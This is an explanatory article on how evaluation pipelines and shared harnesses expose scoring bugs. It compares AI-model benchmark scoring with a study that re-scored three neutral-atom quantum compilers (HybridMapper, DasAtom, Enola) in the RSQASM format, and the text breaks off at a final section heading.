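# Can a common evaluation harness expose bugs that separate benchmark pipelines hide? Quantum compilers and AI models compared

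## What an evaluation pipeline is, and how comparing pipelines finds bugs

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a way of marking them. Researchers use benchmarks to compare tools that do the same job, such as AI models or compilers (programs that turn human-written code into machine instructions). A tool's score also depends on the software that loads the tasks, runs the tool, reads its output, marks it and averages the results, and any of that software can contain bugs. When each developer scores a tool with their own code, a bug in that code carries over into the published comparison, where outsiders have little chance of noticing it.

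In *Practical Insights into Fair Comparison and Evaluation Frame for Neutral-Atom Compilers*, Khusainov, Chen and colleagues (2026) warned that separate benchmark pipelines can hide bugs. They translated the output of three compilers for neutral-atom quantum computers into a common format, RSQASM, and scored it all with one program. They found bugs, and one compiler's reported 415.8-fold advantage over another fell to less than tenfold. AI developers also tend to test models with their own code. Would a common evaluation harness expose similar bugs there, and what would it hide?

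### One question on its way to a score

An evaluation pipeline is all the steps that produce a reported score for a system under test. An evaluation harness is software that uses one set of code to run many tests on many models. In *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the benchmark, which defines what to measure, from the harness, which carries out the measurement.

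Suppose a benchmark asks which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere. The options are (A) oxygen, (B) nitrogen, (C) argon and (D) carbon dioxide, and the stored correct answer, called the key, is B.

The pipeline first loads each question, its answer options and the correct answer from a file. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes a bug at this step, where the loader for a social bias test left the answer options out of the prompt because the dataset stored them in a separate field from the question.

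Next, code builds the prompt by adding instructions (such as to finish with "The answer is" and a letter) and often a few solved examples. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested one model on 1,000 questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, using the same five solved examples and changing only their order. Accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%.

Then the pipeline runs the model under settings such as a cap on the reply's length, measured in tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes). Verma tested the small open model Qwen3-8B on 1,319 school mathematics problems. It scored 0.08% with a cap of eight tokens and 93.18% with a cap of 1,024. At the lower cap, every reply reached the limit, almost always before giving an answer.

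Say the model replies to the atmosphere question, "Nitrogen makes up about 78% of the air. The answer is B." To mark this, a program first has to find the final answer in the text, a step called answer extraction. Some pipelines avoid this step by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each letter, which works only if the code looks for the letter at the right position. Verma found one such set-up that scored Qwen3-14B at 21.1% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from blind guessing, while three compatible set-ups gave 75% to 77%. The same kind of mismatch lowered a Llama model's score by 12.6 percentage points (pp) and a Mistral model's by 1.6, so no fixed correction exists.

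Scoring compares the extracted letter with the answer key and gives the model a point if they match. Averaging divides the points by the number of questions, and someone has to decide how to treat replies with no readable answer. The reported score depends on all these steps, so changing any of them can change the score even if the model stays the same.

### Bug, assumption or design choice

An implementation bug is code that does not do what its programmers intended. For example, a dataset might store the answer key as a number from 0 to 3, while the scoring code reads 1 as A instead of B. *Position* (2026), a paper on why evaluation scores go out of date, describes a real case in its own harness for comparing AI agents. A mismatch between two parts of the harness, written in different programming languages, caused it to record every script failure as a success.

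Zhao and colleagues classified 16,560 problem reports from 57 harnesses. Code that runs but computes wrong results accounted for 8.3% of them, well behind missing features and poor documentation. This share probably understates how common such bugs are, because they cause no crash and users can report a wrong score only if they notice it. For example, one image-analysis metric divided the overlap between a predicted region and the true region by the area of the true region alone, instead of by the total area the two regions cover. This made the metric more lenient, but the scores still looked plausible.

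An inconsistent assumption is a choice that is defensible on its own but differs between the pipelines being compared. Suppose a model gives a readable answer to 80 of 100 questions and gets 60 right. One laboratory leaves unreadable replies out of the average and reports 75%, while another counts them as wrong and reports 60%. Each number is correct under its own convention, but a chart showing both would be misleading. *dQwen3.5* (2026) re-tested other developers' language models in its own harness and compared 18 scores with the published ones. The median gap was about two points, but on two programming tests it was about 13, because the original scripts generated or processed the answers differently.

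A legitimate design choice is one that a benchmark's makers state openly and apply to every system. For example, a form-filling test might give no credit for a correct date in the wrong format, because the format is part of the skill. The same rule becomes an inconsistent assumption when someone compares those scores with scores from a test that accepts any format. Whether the rule is a legitimate choice or an inconsistent assumption depends on the comparison, so inspecting the code alone is not enough to tell.

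### Differential testing

Software engineers have a standard method for finding bugs when nobody knows the right output in advance. In *Differential Testing for Software*, McKeeman (1998) described how his group at the computer maker DIGITAL fed the same randomly generated programs to several C compilers. If one compiler gave a different result from the others, the test might have exposed a bug, and a person investigated. The group found, for example, that one compiler rejected the valid expression 1==1==1. The method saves human effort because a machine can run millions of tests and people examine only the disagreements.

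A disagreement needs explaining, but it doesn't show which program is at fault, and sometimes none is. The C standard leaves certain behaviour open, so two compilers can differ and both be correct. Such a difference is a design choice in the sense above. Quantum software is harder to compare because the same program can give different results on different runs. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues applied differential testing to it in *QDiff* (2021), they had to compare distributions of results statistically before they could treat a difference as a sign of a fault. They found four crash bugs, and two likely causes for most of the unexplained differences on IBM's hardware.

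Users of AI harnesses already make such comparisons informally. One user found the fault in the image metric by checking it against a reference implementation. Another found a bug in a text-summary metric after comparing near-perfect scores with published results.

Comparing programs does not reveal an error that they all share. For example, two scoring programs that both wrongly treat "1,000" and "1000" as different answers will agree with each other.

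In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested how often this happens when people write programs separately. They had 27 students at two universities write the same program from one specification without discussing it. The program decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They ran every version on one million random inputs and compared the output with that of a trusted "gold" program. Six versions never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99% of the inputs.

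If the versions failed independently, they would rarely fail on the same input. With pᵢ as the failure rate of version i, the chance that no version fails on an input is P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇). If P₁ is the chance that exactly one fails, then two or more fail with probability 1 − P₀ − P₁. Over a million inputs, this gives about 127 shared failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, including two inputs on which eight versions failed.

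About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four programmers, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, but rounding makes this fail in borderline cases. Proponents of building reliable systems from several versions of a program objected that better development methods would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a NASA group had reached the same conclusion using programs from a more controlled process. They added that seemingly unrelated mistakes in different parts of two programs could make both fail on the same input.

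Comparison is still useful despite this result. Six versions never failed, so comparing all 27 would have flagged every failure that the gold program revealed. The risk of missing a failure is greater with two or three programs, and researchers usually compare only two when they check a new scorer against an old one. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that an error common to all 27 versions and the gold program would have gone undetected.

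AI-written programs also share failures, as the students' programs did. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and counted 429 shared failures, where independence predicted 115. Programs in different languages and from different vendors' agents made the same geometric mistake, computing the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Majority votes among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 problems and found that voting among three programs gave 43% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. A second scorer from a different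 AI model is therefore a useful check, but it catches fewer errors than it would if the two scorers failed independently.

### Three ways a common layer exposes a fault

One way to find bugs is to check a tool's output while translating it into a shared intermediate representation, a neutral format that one program can process for every tool. The program that does the translation is called an adapter. Whoever writes it has to work out what each instruction in the tool's own format means, and the adapter can check that the translated instructions fit together. Khusainov and colleagues found a bug in the compiler Enola when the translated output included an instruction to move a quantum bit out of a position that held none. This method needs no second tool for comparison, but it catches only violations of rules that someone thought to check, so it misses output that is wrong but consistent.

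Another way is to give every tool's output to one evaluator, the program that computes the score, and compare the new scores with the published ones. The check in *dQwen3.5* worked this way, except that its harness also generated new answers. A large gap suggests a bug or a differing assumption, and the fault may be in either the old pipeline or the new evaluator.

Researchers can narrow the search for a bug by re-scoring, which means marking stored outputs again with different code. The outputs stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the scoring. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports a cybersecurity test whose scorer dropped unreadable answers from the average. When the researchers counted those answers as maximally wrong, scores fell by up to 85.4 percentage points. Re-scoring cannot repair problems from earlier in the pipeline. For example, a reply that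 stopped at the token limit is still incomplete. It also requires the stored outputs. For *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), the researchers wanted to test a new extraction rule but had to generate new texts because they had not kept the originals.

### Ten stored answers, two rules

An invented example shows how much re-scoring can change. Two models each answer five multiple-choice questions, and the prompt asks them to write "The answer is" and a letter. The last-letter scoring rule takes the last option letter anywhere in the reply. The answer-phrase scoring rule takes the letter after "The answer is" and marks the reply wrong if the phrase is missing.

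| Model | Key | Stored reply | Last-letter rule | Answer-phrase rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | B | The answer is B. Option A ignores the tax. | A, wrong | B, right |
| X | D | The answer is D. Option C counts it twice. | C, wrong | D, right |
| X | A | The answer is A. | A, right | A, right |
| X | C | Option B is too small. The answer is C. | C, right | C, right |
| X | B | The answer is D. Option C is too large. | C, wrong | D, wrong |
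| Y | B | The answer is B. | B, right | B, right |
| Y | D | D | D, right | none, wrong |
| Y | A | The answer is A. | A, right | A, right |
| Y | C | The answer is C. | C, right | C, right |
| Y | B | The answer is A. | A, wrong | A, wrong |

Model Y wins by 80% to 40% under the last-letter rule, but model X wins by 80% to 60% under the answer-phrase rule. A person who read all ten replies would score both models at 80%.

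The last-letter rule has a bug, because it marks model X on its remarks about the wrong options. Giving no credit for a bare "D" is a fair design choice if the test is meant to cover following instructions, but a distortion if the test is only about knowledge. Comparing the extracted letters also reduces the reading, since the rules extract different letters from only four of the ten replies, and a person needs to read only those. Comparing only the marks would miss one of the four, model X's last reply, because both rules mark it wrong after extracting different letters.

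Researchers have made the last-letter mistake in real evaluations. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a scorer that accepted the last option mentioned as the answer, although the prompt asked for a separate answer line. On one test, this created a false gain of 29.8 percentage points for a model with extra training, and the researchers withdrew the result. But last-answer rules are not always worse. When Verma scored the same 1,319 mathematics replies in three ways, taking the last number gave a score of 90.37%, requiring a special marker gave 87.87%, and a looser search for phrases and equals signs gave 54.59%.

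Rankings can change with the scoring rule even when no rule is faulty. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares strict matching with grading by another AI model, using the same answers from twelve models to questions on Indian financial regulation. The two methods ranked different models first, and only one model kept its rank. Strict matching measures whether an answer reproduces the reference format, while the AI judge assesses its substance, so neither ranking is the correct one in general.

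### Output, task or record

Researchers standardize different parts of the pipeline in different projects, and their choice limits which faults they can find. If they standardize only the output, each tool runs as its developers set it up, and one evaluator scores the results. This removes differences in scoring from the comparison, but differences in prompts or run settings can remain.

Using a common task standardizes earlier stages of the pipeline too. Every system gets the same questions or the same working environment, and usually one harness runs and scores them all. Most of the pipeline is then shared, but a bug in the harness affects every score, and there is no second pipeline to compare against.

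In the simplest arrangement, developers share only a record of results. They keep their own pipelines and submit their scores and settings in a common format. Anyone can then see when two reported scores for the same model on the same benchmark disagree, and may also see that one run allowed longer replies. To find out which score is right, they need the stored outputs or a new run.

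## Three quantum compilers translated into one format

Each compiler's developers had estimated success with their own formula, and the formulas counted different things. Khusainov and colleagues then scored all three compilers with one evaluator.

### What a quantum compiler does

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, each of which can hold 0, 1 or a combination of the two. A quantum program, or circuit, is a sequence of gates, which are operations on one or more qubits. Programmers usually write circuits as if any two qubits could interact, but most machines allow only nearby qubits to interact and support only a few kinds of gate. A quantum compiler rewrites the circuit so that a particular machine can run it.

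*Computational Capabilities and Compiler Development for Neutral Atom Quantum Processors* (Schmid, Locher and colleagues, 2023) divides compilation into synthesis, mapping and scheduling. Synthesis replaces each gate with gates that the machine supports. Mapping assigns the circuit's qubits to physical ones and adds operations that bring distant qubits together. Scheduling sets when each gate runs and which gates run at the same time.

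The compiled circuit should do the same calculation as the original, but it usually contains more operations, each of which can fail. Developers therefore compare compilers by how likely the compiled circuits are to run without error.

### Why moving an atom costs time and fidelity

In a neutral-atom computer, each qubit is a single atom that laser light holds in place. *A tweezer array with 6100 highly coherent atomic qubits* (2024) describes one large array and reports moving atoms accurately over 610 micrometres (µm). Some traps are fixed. Others are where movable rows and columns of light cross, so the machine can carry atoms by shifting a row or column. Rows may not cross each other, and neither may columns, because the atoms could collide and escape.

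Two atoms interact when they are a few micrometres apart and a laser excites them to a high-energy Rydberg state. This interaction performs a CZ gate, the basic two-qubit gate of these machines. If the atoms are too far apart, the compiler can insert SWAP gates, which exchange the states of nearby atoms until the two states that need to interact are close together. Each SWAP takes three CZ gates. An operation's fidelity measures how close it comes to the ideal result, and the compilers' formulas treat it as the probability of success. If each CZ gate has a fidelity of 99.5%, a SWAP has about a 98.5% chance of success.

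The alternative is shuttling, which carries one atom to the other. It adds no gates, but it is slow. In *A quantum processor based on coherent transport of entangled atom arrays*, Bluvstein, Levine and colleagues (2021) moved pairs of atoms 110 µm apart and saw no loss of fidelity as long as the move took at least 200 microseconds (µs), an average speed of at most 0.55 µm/µs. At higher speeds they began to lose atoms. A CZ gate takes 0.2 to 0.4 µs, so a machine could run hundreds in sequence during such a move.

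The other atoms gradually lose their quantum state while they wait, which is called decoherence. Two time constants describe it. T₁ measures how quickly an atom falls from state 1 to state 0, and can be around 100 seconds. T₂ measures how quickly the relation between the two parts of a combined state blurs, and is about 1.5 seconds in the experiments that the compiler developers used.

On a 30-qubit machine, one 200 µs move adds 6,000 µs of waiting across all the atoms. That is 0.4% of T₂, so it lowers the chance of success by about 0.4%, nearly as much as an extra CZ gate. Passing an atom between a fixed and a movable trap takes another 15 to 20 µs and can fail. A long circuit can need hundreds of moves, so a compiler can greatly improve the chance of success by making moves fewer, shorter or simultaneous.

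### Three compilers and three success formulas

*Hybrid Circuit Mapping* (Schmid, Park and colleagues, 2023) presents HybridMapper, which can use both SWAP gates and shuttling moves. For each gate, it estimates how many SWAPs or moves it would need and compares the two options' chances of success. Users can also restrict it to SWAPs or to moves.

*DasAtom* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) splits the circuit into parts. For each part, it finds an arrangement of the atoms in which every gate can run without moving them. It shuttles atoms only between one arrangement and the next.

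*Compilation for Dynamically Field-Programmable Qubit Arrays with Efficient and Provably Near-Optimal Scheduling* (Tan, Lin and Cong, 2024) presents Enola, a compiler that groups CZ gates into stages and moves atoms between stages. For gates that can run in any order, Enola represents each qubit as a point and each gate as a line between two points. It then colours the lines so that lines that meet at a point have different colours, and each colour becomes a stage. This method needs at most one stage more than the minimum.

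All three teams calculated their scores from a formula instead of running the compiled circuits on a quantum computer. HybridMapper and DasAtom use versions of the approximate success probability (ASP) that Schmid, Locher and colleagues proposed. ASP multiplies together the fidelities of all operations and a factor for decoherence. Schmid, Locher and colleagues called it "only a very rough estimate", because the true fidelity of the output depends on how the individual errors interact.

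In a common notation, the three formulas are:

```
HybridMapper   P = exp(−I/Te) × (fidelities of all operations, multiplied)
DasAtom        P = exp(−I/T2) × fcz^g × ftr^m
Enola          P = f1^k × fcz^g × fex^(nS − 2g) × ftr^m × Π(1 − Iq/T2)
```

P is the estimated chance of success, I is the total idle time of all qubits, and Iq is the idle time of one qubit. The circuit has n qubits, k one-qubit gates, g CZ gates, m transfers between traps and S stages. The f terms are the fidelities of a one-qubit gate (f1), a CZ gate (fcz), a transfer (ftr) and an atom that the laser excites without a gate (fex). Π means the product over all qubits. Te is the effective coherence time, T₁T₂/(T₁ + T₂).

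| | HybridMapper | DasAtom | Enola |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-qubit gates | Counted | Treated as free of error | In the formula, but left out of the results |
| Atoms excited without a gate | No term | No term | 99.75% fidelity per atom and stage |
| Transfers between traps | Depends on the hardware setting | 100% fidelity, so they cost only time | 99.9% fidelity each |
| Coherence time | Effective, from T₁ and T₂ | T₂ | T₂ |
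| Decay | Exponential | Exponential | First-order |
| Movement time | Distance ÷ speed | Distance ÷ speed | Square root of distance ÷ 2,750 m/s² |
| Reported score | Negative logarithm of a ratio | Probability | Probability |

An example from the Enola paper shows how much the formula matters. Seven atoms go through one stage with three CZ gates, after three transfers and a move of 21.21 µm. The CZ gates contribute 0.995³, or 98.51%. One atom is excited without taking part in a gate, which lowers this to 98.26%. Multiplying by 99.70% for the transfers and 99.96% for decoherence gives 97.92%. DasAtom's formula, with its default settings, would give the same stage about 98.5%. If a circuit repeated the stage a hundred times, it would score about 12% under Enola's formula and 21% under DasAtom's.

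Most of that gap comes from the transfers and the excited atom. Enola makes four transfers for each gate, because it picks up an atom and drops it off, then does both again to return it. For a 100-gate circuit, transfers alone would multiply Enola's score by 0.67 under its own formula and by 1 under DasAtom's default.

The term for excited atoms reflects a difference in hardware. Enola assumes a laser that lights up all the atoms at once, so a stage with a single gate among 30 atoms exposes the other 28 to error and lowers the score by about 7%. DasAtom assumes lasers that target individual atoms, so it doesn't need this term. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that no existing machine combined such lasers with shuttling. Because each formula fits a different machine, their scores are not directly comparable.

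The formulas also reflect what the developers tried to improve. Tan and colleagues designed Enola to use few stages because they had found that two-qubit gates caused the most error. On 90-qubit test circuits, its predecessor OLSQ-DPQA needed 14.6 stages on average and Enola needed 4. This raised the combined two-qubit-gate term from about 0.04 to 0.41. Enola did worse on decoherence, because fewer stages required more movement, but its overall score was 5.9 times as high. A formula without the term for excited atoms would give Enola less credit for using few stages.

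The choice of decay model matters less at these time scales. If 30 qubits each wait 0.1 seconds and T₂ is 1.5 seconds, exponential decay gives 13.5% and Enola's first-order version gives 12.6%. Using the effective coherence time, with T₁ at 100 seconds, gives 13.1%. The first-order version fails for long waits because its factor becomes negative once a qubit has waited longer than T₂.

HybridMapper's published scores also differ because they compare the estimated success of the mapped circuit with that of the original circuit. Khusainov and colleagues object that the original cannot yet run on the machine, so its chance of success has no clear meaning.

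They also write that movement does not add to decoherence in HybridMapper, unlike in the other two compilers. HybridMapper's own results contradict this. In one test, the compiler processed a 200-qubit quantum Fourier transform, a common component of quantum algorithms. It used only moves, added no CZ gates and assumed perfect shuttling fidelity, yet the estimated success still fell sharply. Only the idle-time term can explain the drop. The paper does not make clear whether an atom counts as idle while it is moving.

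### How long a move takes

Khusainov and colleagues print Enola's movement time as t = d/v², where d is distance and v is speed, which cannot be right because distance divided by squared speed is not a time. The Enola paper gives d/t² = a, where a is 2,750 m/s², so t = √(d/a). The paper on Enola's predecessor, *Compiling Quantum Circuits for Dynamically Field-Programmable Neutral Atoms Array Processors* by Tan, Bluvstein and colleagues (2023), also uses a square root. It gives the time as 200 µs × √(d/110 µm) and explains that this keeps the heating of the atoms constant.

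The misprint does not affect the new scores, because the common evaluator uses distance divided by speed for every compiler. But the two real rules give quite different times:

| Distance | Distance ÷ speed (0.55 µm/µs) | Enola's square-root rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 µm | 5.5 µs | 33 µs |
| 15 µm | 27 µs | 74 µs |
| 110 µm | 200 µs | 200 µs |
| 440 µm | 800 µs | 400 µs |

The two rules agree at 110 µm because both take their constants from the experiment by Bluvstein and colleagues. Its speed test covered only one distance, so it does not show which rule is better at other distances. The difference between the rules is an inconsistent assumption rather than a bug, and it makes short moves look much slower under Enola's rule.

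### RSQASM and the common evaluator

RSQASM stands for Routed and Scheduled QASM, and extends QASM, a text format for quantum circuits. It describes a circuit after compilation, including where each atom is and when it moves. The following invented program runs on a grid of three rows and three columns, with atoms in cells 0, 2 and 8 at the start:

```
RSQASM 1.0;
h q[0]; h q[8];
move q[2], q[1];
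cz q[0], q[1]; move q[8], q[2];
cz q[1], q[2];
```

RSQASM numbers the cells from left to right and top to bottom, starting at 0. The top row contains cells 0 to 2, and cell 8 is at the bottom right. After the header, each line is one stage, and everything on a line happens in parallel.

The first stage applies a one-qubit Hadamard gate (h) to the atoms in cells 0 and 8. The second moves the atom in cell 2 next to the one in cell 0. The third applies a CZ gate to these two atoms while moving the atom from cell 8 to cell 2. The last applies a CZ gate to the atoms now in cells 1 and 2.

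The number in brackets always refers to a cell, so q[2] means one atom in the second stage and a different one in the last. To follow the program, the evaluator has to track which cells are occupied. This also lets it detect impossible instructions, such as a move from an empty cell.

Khusainov and colleagues introduce the format with an example that would fail such a check if run as one program. It moves an atom from cell 3 to cell 4. A later line applies a gate to the empty cell 3 and moves another atom into the occupied cell 4. They offer the example only as an illustration, but it shows how easily a reader can miss this kind of error.

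A separate file describes the hardware, including the grid, the gate times and the fidelities. From the two files, the evaluator calculates:

```
P = exp(−I/Te) × (fidelities of all gates, multiplied) × ftr^(2s)
I = n × T − (durations of all gates, added)
```

Here s is the number of moves and T is the run time of the whole circuit. Each move involves two transfers, one into a movable trap and one out of it, so it takes two transfer times plus distance divided by speed. A stage lasts as long as its longest operation.

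With the hardware values that Khusainov and colleagues chose, the four stages of the invented program take 2, 41.8, 43.6 and 0.2 µs. The total run time is about 87.7 µs, and the three atoms are idle for a combined 259 µs or so. Decoherence gives a factor of 99.98%, the gates 99.90% and the moves 99.96%, so P is about 99.84%. Two short moves take up nearly all of the run time, and most of that time is spent on transfers.

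The evaluator takes its exponential decay and effective coherence time from HybridMapper. As in DasAtom and Enola, movement lengthens the run time and so increases decoherence. The evaluator counts one-qubit gates but leaves out Enola's term for excited atoms.

The idle-time formula also contains a small error. A CZ gate keeps two qubits busy, so its duration should be subtracted twice, but the formula subtracts it only once. The original ASP formula and DasAtom's version contain the same error. It hardly affects the score, since 1,000 CZ gates of 0.2 µs add only 200 µs of false idle time. But comparing the formulas' results would not reveal the error, because they all share it.

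### What the adapters had to reconstruct

HybridMapper's output was already close to RSQASM. Its adapter removes a few declarations and comments and adds the header. It also places the atoms in the grid row by row, because that version of the compiler did not let users choose a starting arrangement. HybridMapper can also produce a more detailed output with the exact movements of rows and columns, but Khusainov and colleagues did not write an adapter for it.

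Enola's output lists every step and the state of the grid, so the adapter can determine which atoms take part in which gate. The output omits the one-qubit gates because Enola removes them before it arranges the CZ gates. To restore them, Khusainov and colleagues modified Enola to also save the original circuit. Their adapter drops the parts of Enola's hardware description that the evaluator does not use.

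DasAtom required the most work. The original program outputs finished scores and only partial information about the atoms' positions. Khusainov and colleagues changed it to also save its internal data, including the sequence of atom arrangements, the gates for each arrangement and the moves between them. The adapter then restores the missing one-qubit gates and turns the arrangements into explicit instructions.

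The list of moves could not always be carried out as written. Suppose three atoms have to change places in a cycle, from cell 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 1. A trap can hold only one atom, so none of them can move directly to its target until another atom gets out of the way. The worked example in the DasAtom paper contains such a cycle, but its set of moves includes only the three direct ones. Huang and colleagues do explain elsewhere in the paper that an atom in the way has to move aside.

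The adapter solves this by moving the atoms one by one into the next row, and from there to their targets. A cycle of three atoms then takes six moves, although four would be enough. Khusainov and colleagues chose this cautious method because they did not want to improve DasAtom's result by hand. A better adapter could use fewer moves, so even a translation that seems purely technical can affect a score.

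### The faults, and how they came to light

The clearest bug was in Enola. A QASM circuit can contain a barrier, an instruction that tells the compiler not to rearrange gates across a point but does nothing to the qubits. Enola treated every two-qubit instruction as a CZ gate, so it turned a two-qubit barrier into a gate and moved atoms to carry it out. This bug caused the error the adapter caught, a move from an empty trap.

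The bug could lower Enola's score and also make the compiled circuit perform a different calculation from the original. In an example from Khusainov and colleagues, a CZ gate precedes a barrier on the same two qubits. Enola would apply the CZ gate twice, and the two gates would cancel out. No success formula would show this, because the formulas estimate whether gates run without error, not whether they are the right gates. Finding such mistakes reliably requires a separate check that the two circuits are equivalent.

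Khusainov and colleagues traced the bug to a single line of Enola's public code. A careful reader or a simple test that counted the CZ gates in a circuit with a barrier could have found it. Translation exposed the bug without anyone having to suspect it first.

The compilers also received different input circuits. DasAtom and Enola both use Qiskit, IBM's quantum programming toolkit, to convert a circuit into supported gates. Qiskit can also simplify the circuit during this step, and its optimization level controls how much. DasAtom sets the level to 0, meaning no optimization. Enola does not specify a level, so it gets Qiskit's default, which is 1 in the version Enola uses and 2 in newer versions. HybridMapper has no conversion step and takes the circuit as it is.

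Either setting would be reasonable for a compiler on its own, so this is an inconsistent assumption. It also undermines the Enola paper's decision to ignore one-qubit gates. Tan and colleagues expected every compiler to have the same number of them, which is not true if the input circuits differ. The problem could be found without a shared format, since the setting is visible in the code and the gate counts differ. Khusainov and colleagues fixed it by converting every circuit at level 0 before giving it to the compilers.

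Enola could also place atoms outside the declared grid. This is a bug, because the machine in the hardware description could not run the result. A formula in the Enola paper may explain it. To reduce the number of positions it has to search, Enola limits atoms to a region whose width depends on the larger of two numbers: the declared grid limit, and four more than the rounded-down square root of the number of qubits. For 30 qubits, the second number is 9, so Enola could still place atoms outside a smaller grid. Using the smaller number would have avoided this and better suited the aim of reducing the search.

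Anyone who compared Enola's coordinates with the declared grid could have noticed the problem, but the adapter had to make that comparison to fit the atoms into the evaluator's grid. Khusainov and colleagues left the bug in place and had their adapter set the grid size from the largest coordinate that Enola uses.

HybridMapper appeared to fail on three of four additional test circuits. Some compiled files ended early, and the gate counts were inconsistent. Khusainov and colleagues call the failures "apparent" and do not identify the cause, so a bug in HybridMapper is likely but not certain. They excluded the affected scores, which was important because a circuit that ends early has fewer gates that can fail, so a success formula would tend to give it a higher score. Counting the gates before and after compilation would have revealed the problem even without a shared format.

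DasAtom's incomplete move lists are a better argument for the shared format. Each move looks reasonable on its own, and the conflict appears only when a program carries out the moves on a grid that allows one atom per trap. Whether this is a bug depends on the list's purpose. An intermediate plan can leave out the extra moves, but a score based on it would understate how much shuttling is needed.

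In an earlier study, Khusainov aligned the same three compilers by hand and found fixed values in Enola's source code that distorted its movement times under other hardware settings. Khusainov and colleagues corrected these values and the barrier bug in their own copy of Enola. Their new scores therefore come from modified versions of Enola and DasAtom, not the exact programs the original developers tested.

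## How a 415.8-fold advantage shrank, and how neutral the evaluator was

The quantum Fourier transform makes every qubit interact with every other, so compiling it takes a lot of routing. On a 30-qubit version, Huang and colleagues reported that DasAtom's estimated fidelity was 415.8 times Enola's, and they expected the advantage to grow exponentially with the number of qubits. They placed DasAtom's atoms 3 µm apart and Enola's 15 µm apart. In both setups, two atoms could interact if they were within 6 µm of each other, a distance called the interaction radius.

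Khusainov and colleagues objected that these set-ups are not comparable. DasAtom's atoms could interact across two grid steps, while Enola's had to move to interact even with their nearest neighbours. The common evaluator puts every compiler's atoms on a grid with 1 µm steps. Khusainov and colleagues tried an interaction radius of 6 µm, as in the original claim, and one of 2 µm, which restores DasAtom's reach of two steps.

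The table gives the approximate success probability (ASP) for the 30-qubit Fourier transform, with HybridMapper restricted to moves.

| Evaluation | DasAtom | Enola | HybridMapper | DasAtom ÷ Enola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius 6 µm | 44.47% | 5.46% | 41.73% | 8.1 |
| Radius 2 µm | 26.58% | 5.46% | 34.04% | 4.9 |
| Radius 2 µm, Enola's redundant moves collapsed | 26.58% | 8.14% | 34.04% | 3.3 |

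Khusainov's earlier thesis, which aligned the compilers by hand, had put the gap at about 5.5-fold. The two results support each other only weakly, because the same researcher led both studies and reused some of the corrections.

DasAtom made no moves at 6 µm, probably because a reach of six grid steps covers almost the whole arrangement. The 2 µm row, where HybridMapper overtakes DasAtom, is therefore closer to the original experiment. Enola's score is the same at both radii, which suggests that the radius setting did not affect how it planned its moves.

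The gap also depends on the circuit. On four other 30-qubit circuits at 2 µm, DasAtom's lead over Enola ranged from under 1% to a factor of 4.8. All five circuits have the same number of qubits, so the results cannot show whether the advantage grows exponentially, as claimed.

### Collapsing Enola's moves

Enola's translated output contains moves that seem to achieve nothing. In one fragment, an atom goes from cell 1034 to cell 1028 and straight back. In another, it travels to its target through an intermediate cell. Khusainov and colleagues removed the obvious cases, which cut the number of moves from 1,828 to 937 and the distance by 6,003.69 µm. They did not build a new schedule, but estimated the new score like this:

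```
Travel time saved   6,003.69 ÷ 0.55            =    10,915.8 µs
Idle time saved     30 × 10,915.8              =   327,474 µs
New idle time       2,747,600 − 327,474        = 2,420,126 µs
Decoherence factor  exp(−2,420,126/1,477,833)  = 19.4%
Movement factor     0.9999^(2 × 937)           = 82.9%
ASP                 19.4% × 50.53% × 82.9%     =  8.1%
```

The effective coherence time is 1,477,833 µs, and the gate factor is 50.53% for every compiler that adds no gates.

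This calculation leaves out most of the saving. Under the evaluator's own model, every move also takes two transfers of 20 µs each, and Khusainov and colleagues subtracted only the travel time. The correction below is this text's own arithmetic:

```
Transfer time saved  891 × 40                   =    35,640 µs
Idle time saved      30 × 35,640                = 1,069,200 µs
New idle time        2,420,126 − 1,069,200      = 1,350,926 µs
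Decoherence factor   exp(−1,350,926/1,477,833)  = 40.1%
ASP                  40.1% × 50.53% × 82.9%     = 16.8%
DasAtom ÷ Enola      26.58% ÷ 16.8%             =  1.6
```

Both calculations assume that the removed moves ran one after another. The printed fragments are consistent with this, since each redundant move is on its own line and therefore in its own stage. If some of the moves ran in parallel, the corrected gap would be between 1.6 and 3.3.

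The case for removing the moves at all is less clear. Khusainov and colleagues call the step normalization, because the other compilers' outputs leave out this low-level detail. They acknowledge that Enola may need some of the moves to stop rows and columns of traps from crossing. But many of them have a simpler explanation. Enola carries an atom to its partner and back for every gate, so the circuit's 870 CZ gates take about 1,740 moves, close to the 1,828 in the translated output. Many of the "redundant" moves are probably part of Enola's schedule, and removing them credits Enola with a better schedule than it produced. The 4.9 in the table is a fairer measure of Enola as it stands.

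DasAtom's translation may also have lowered its score. Its movement factor at 2 µm is 88.58%, which implies about 606 moves at 99.99% fidelity per transfer. *Optimal Compilation Strategies for QFT Circuits in Neutral-Atom Quantum Computing* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports only 460 transfers, or 230 moves, from running DasAtom on a 30-qubit Fourier transform with the same two-step reach. The adapter's cautious detours through the next row could account for much of the difference.

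If DasAtom had needed only 230 moves, the same kind of arithmetic would give it about 39%, which is 2.3 times Enola's corrected score and again ahead of HybridMapper. This estimate is rough because the two studies may have used different versions of DasAtom or of the circuit. Still, HybridMapper's lead at 2 µm is small enough that an adapter's implementation could have produced it.

### Where the factor of 415.8 came from

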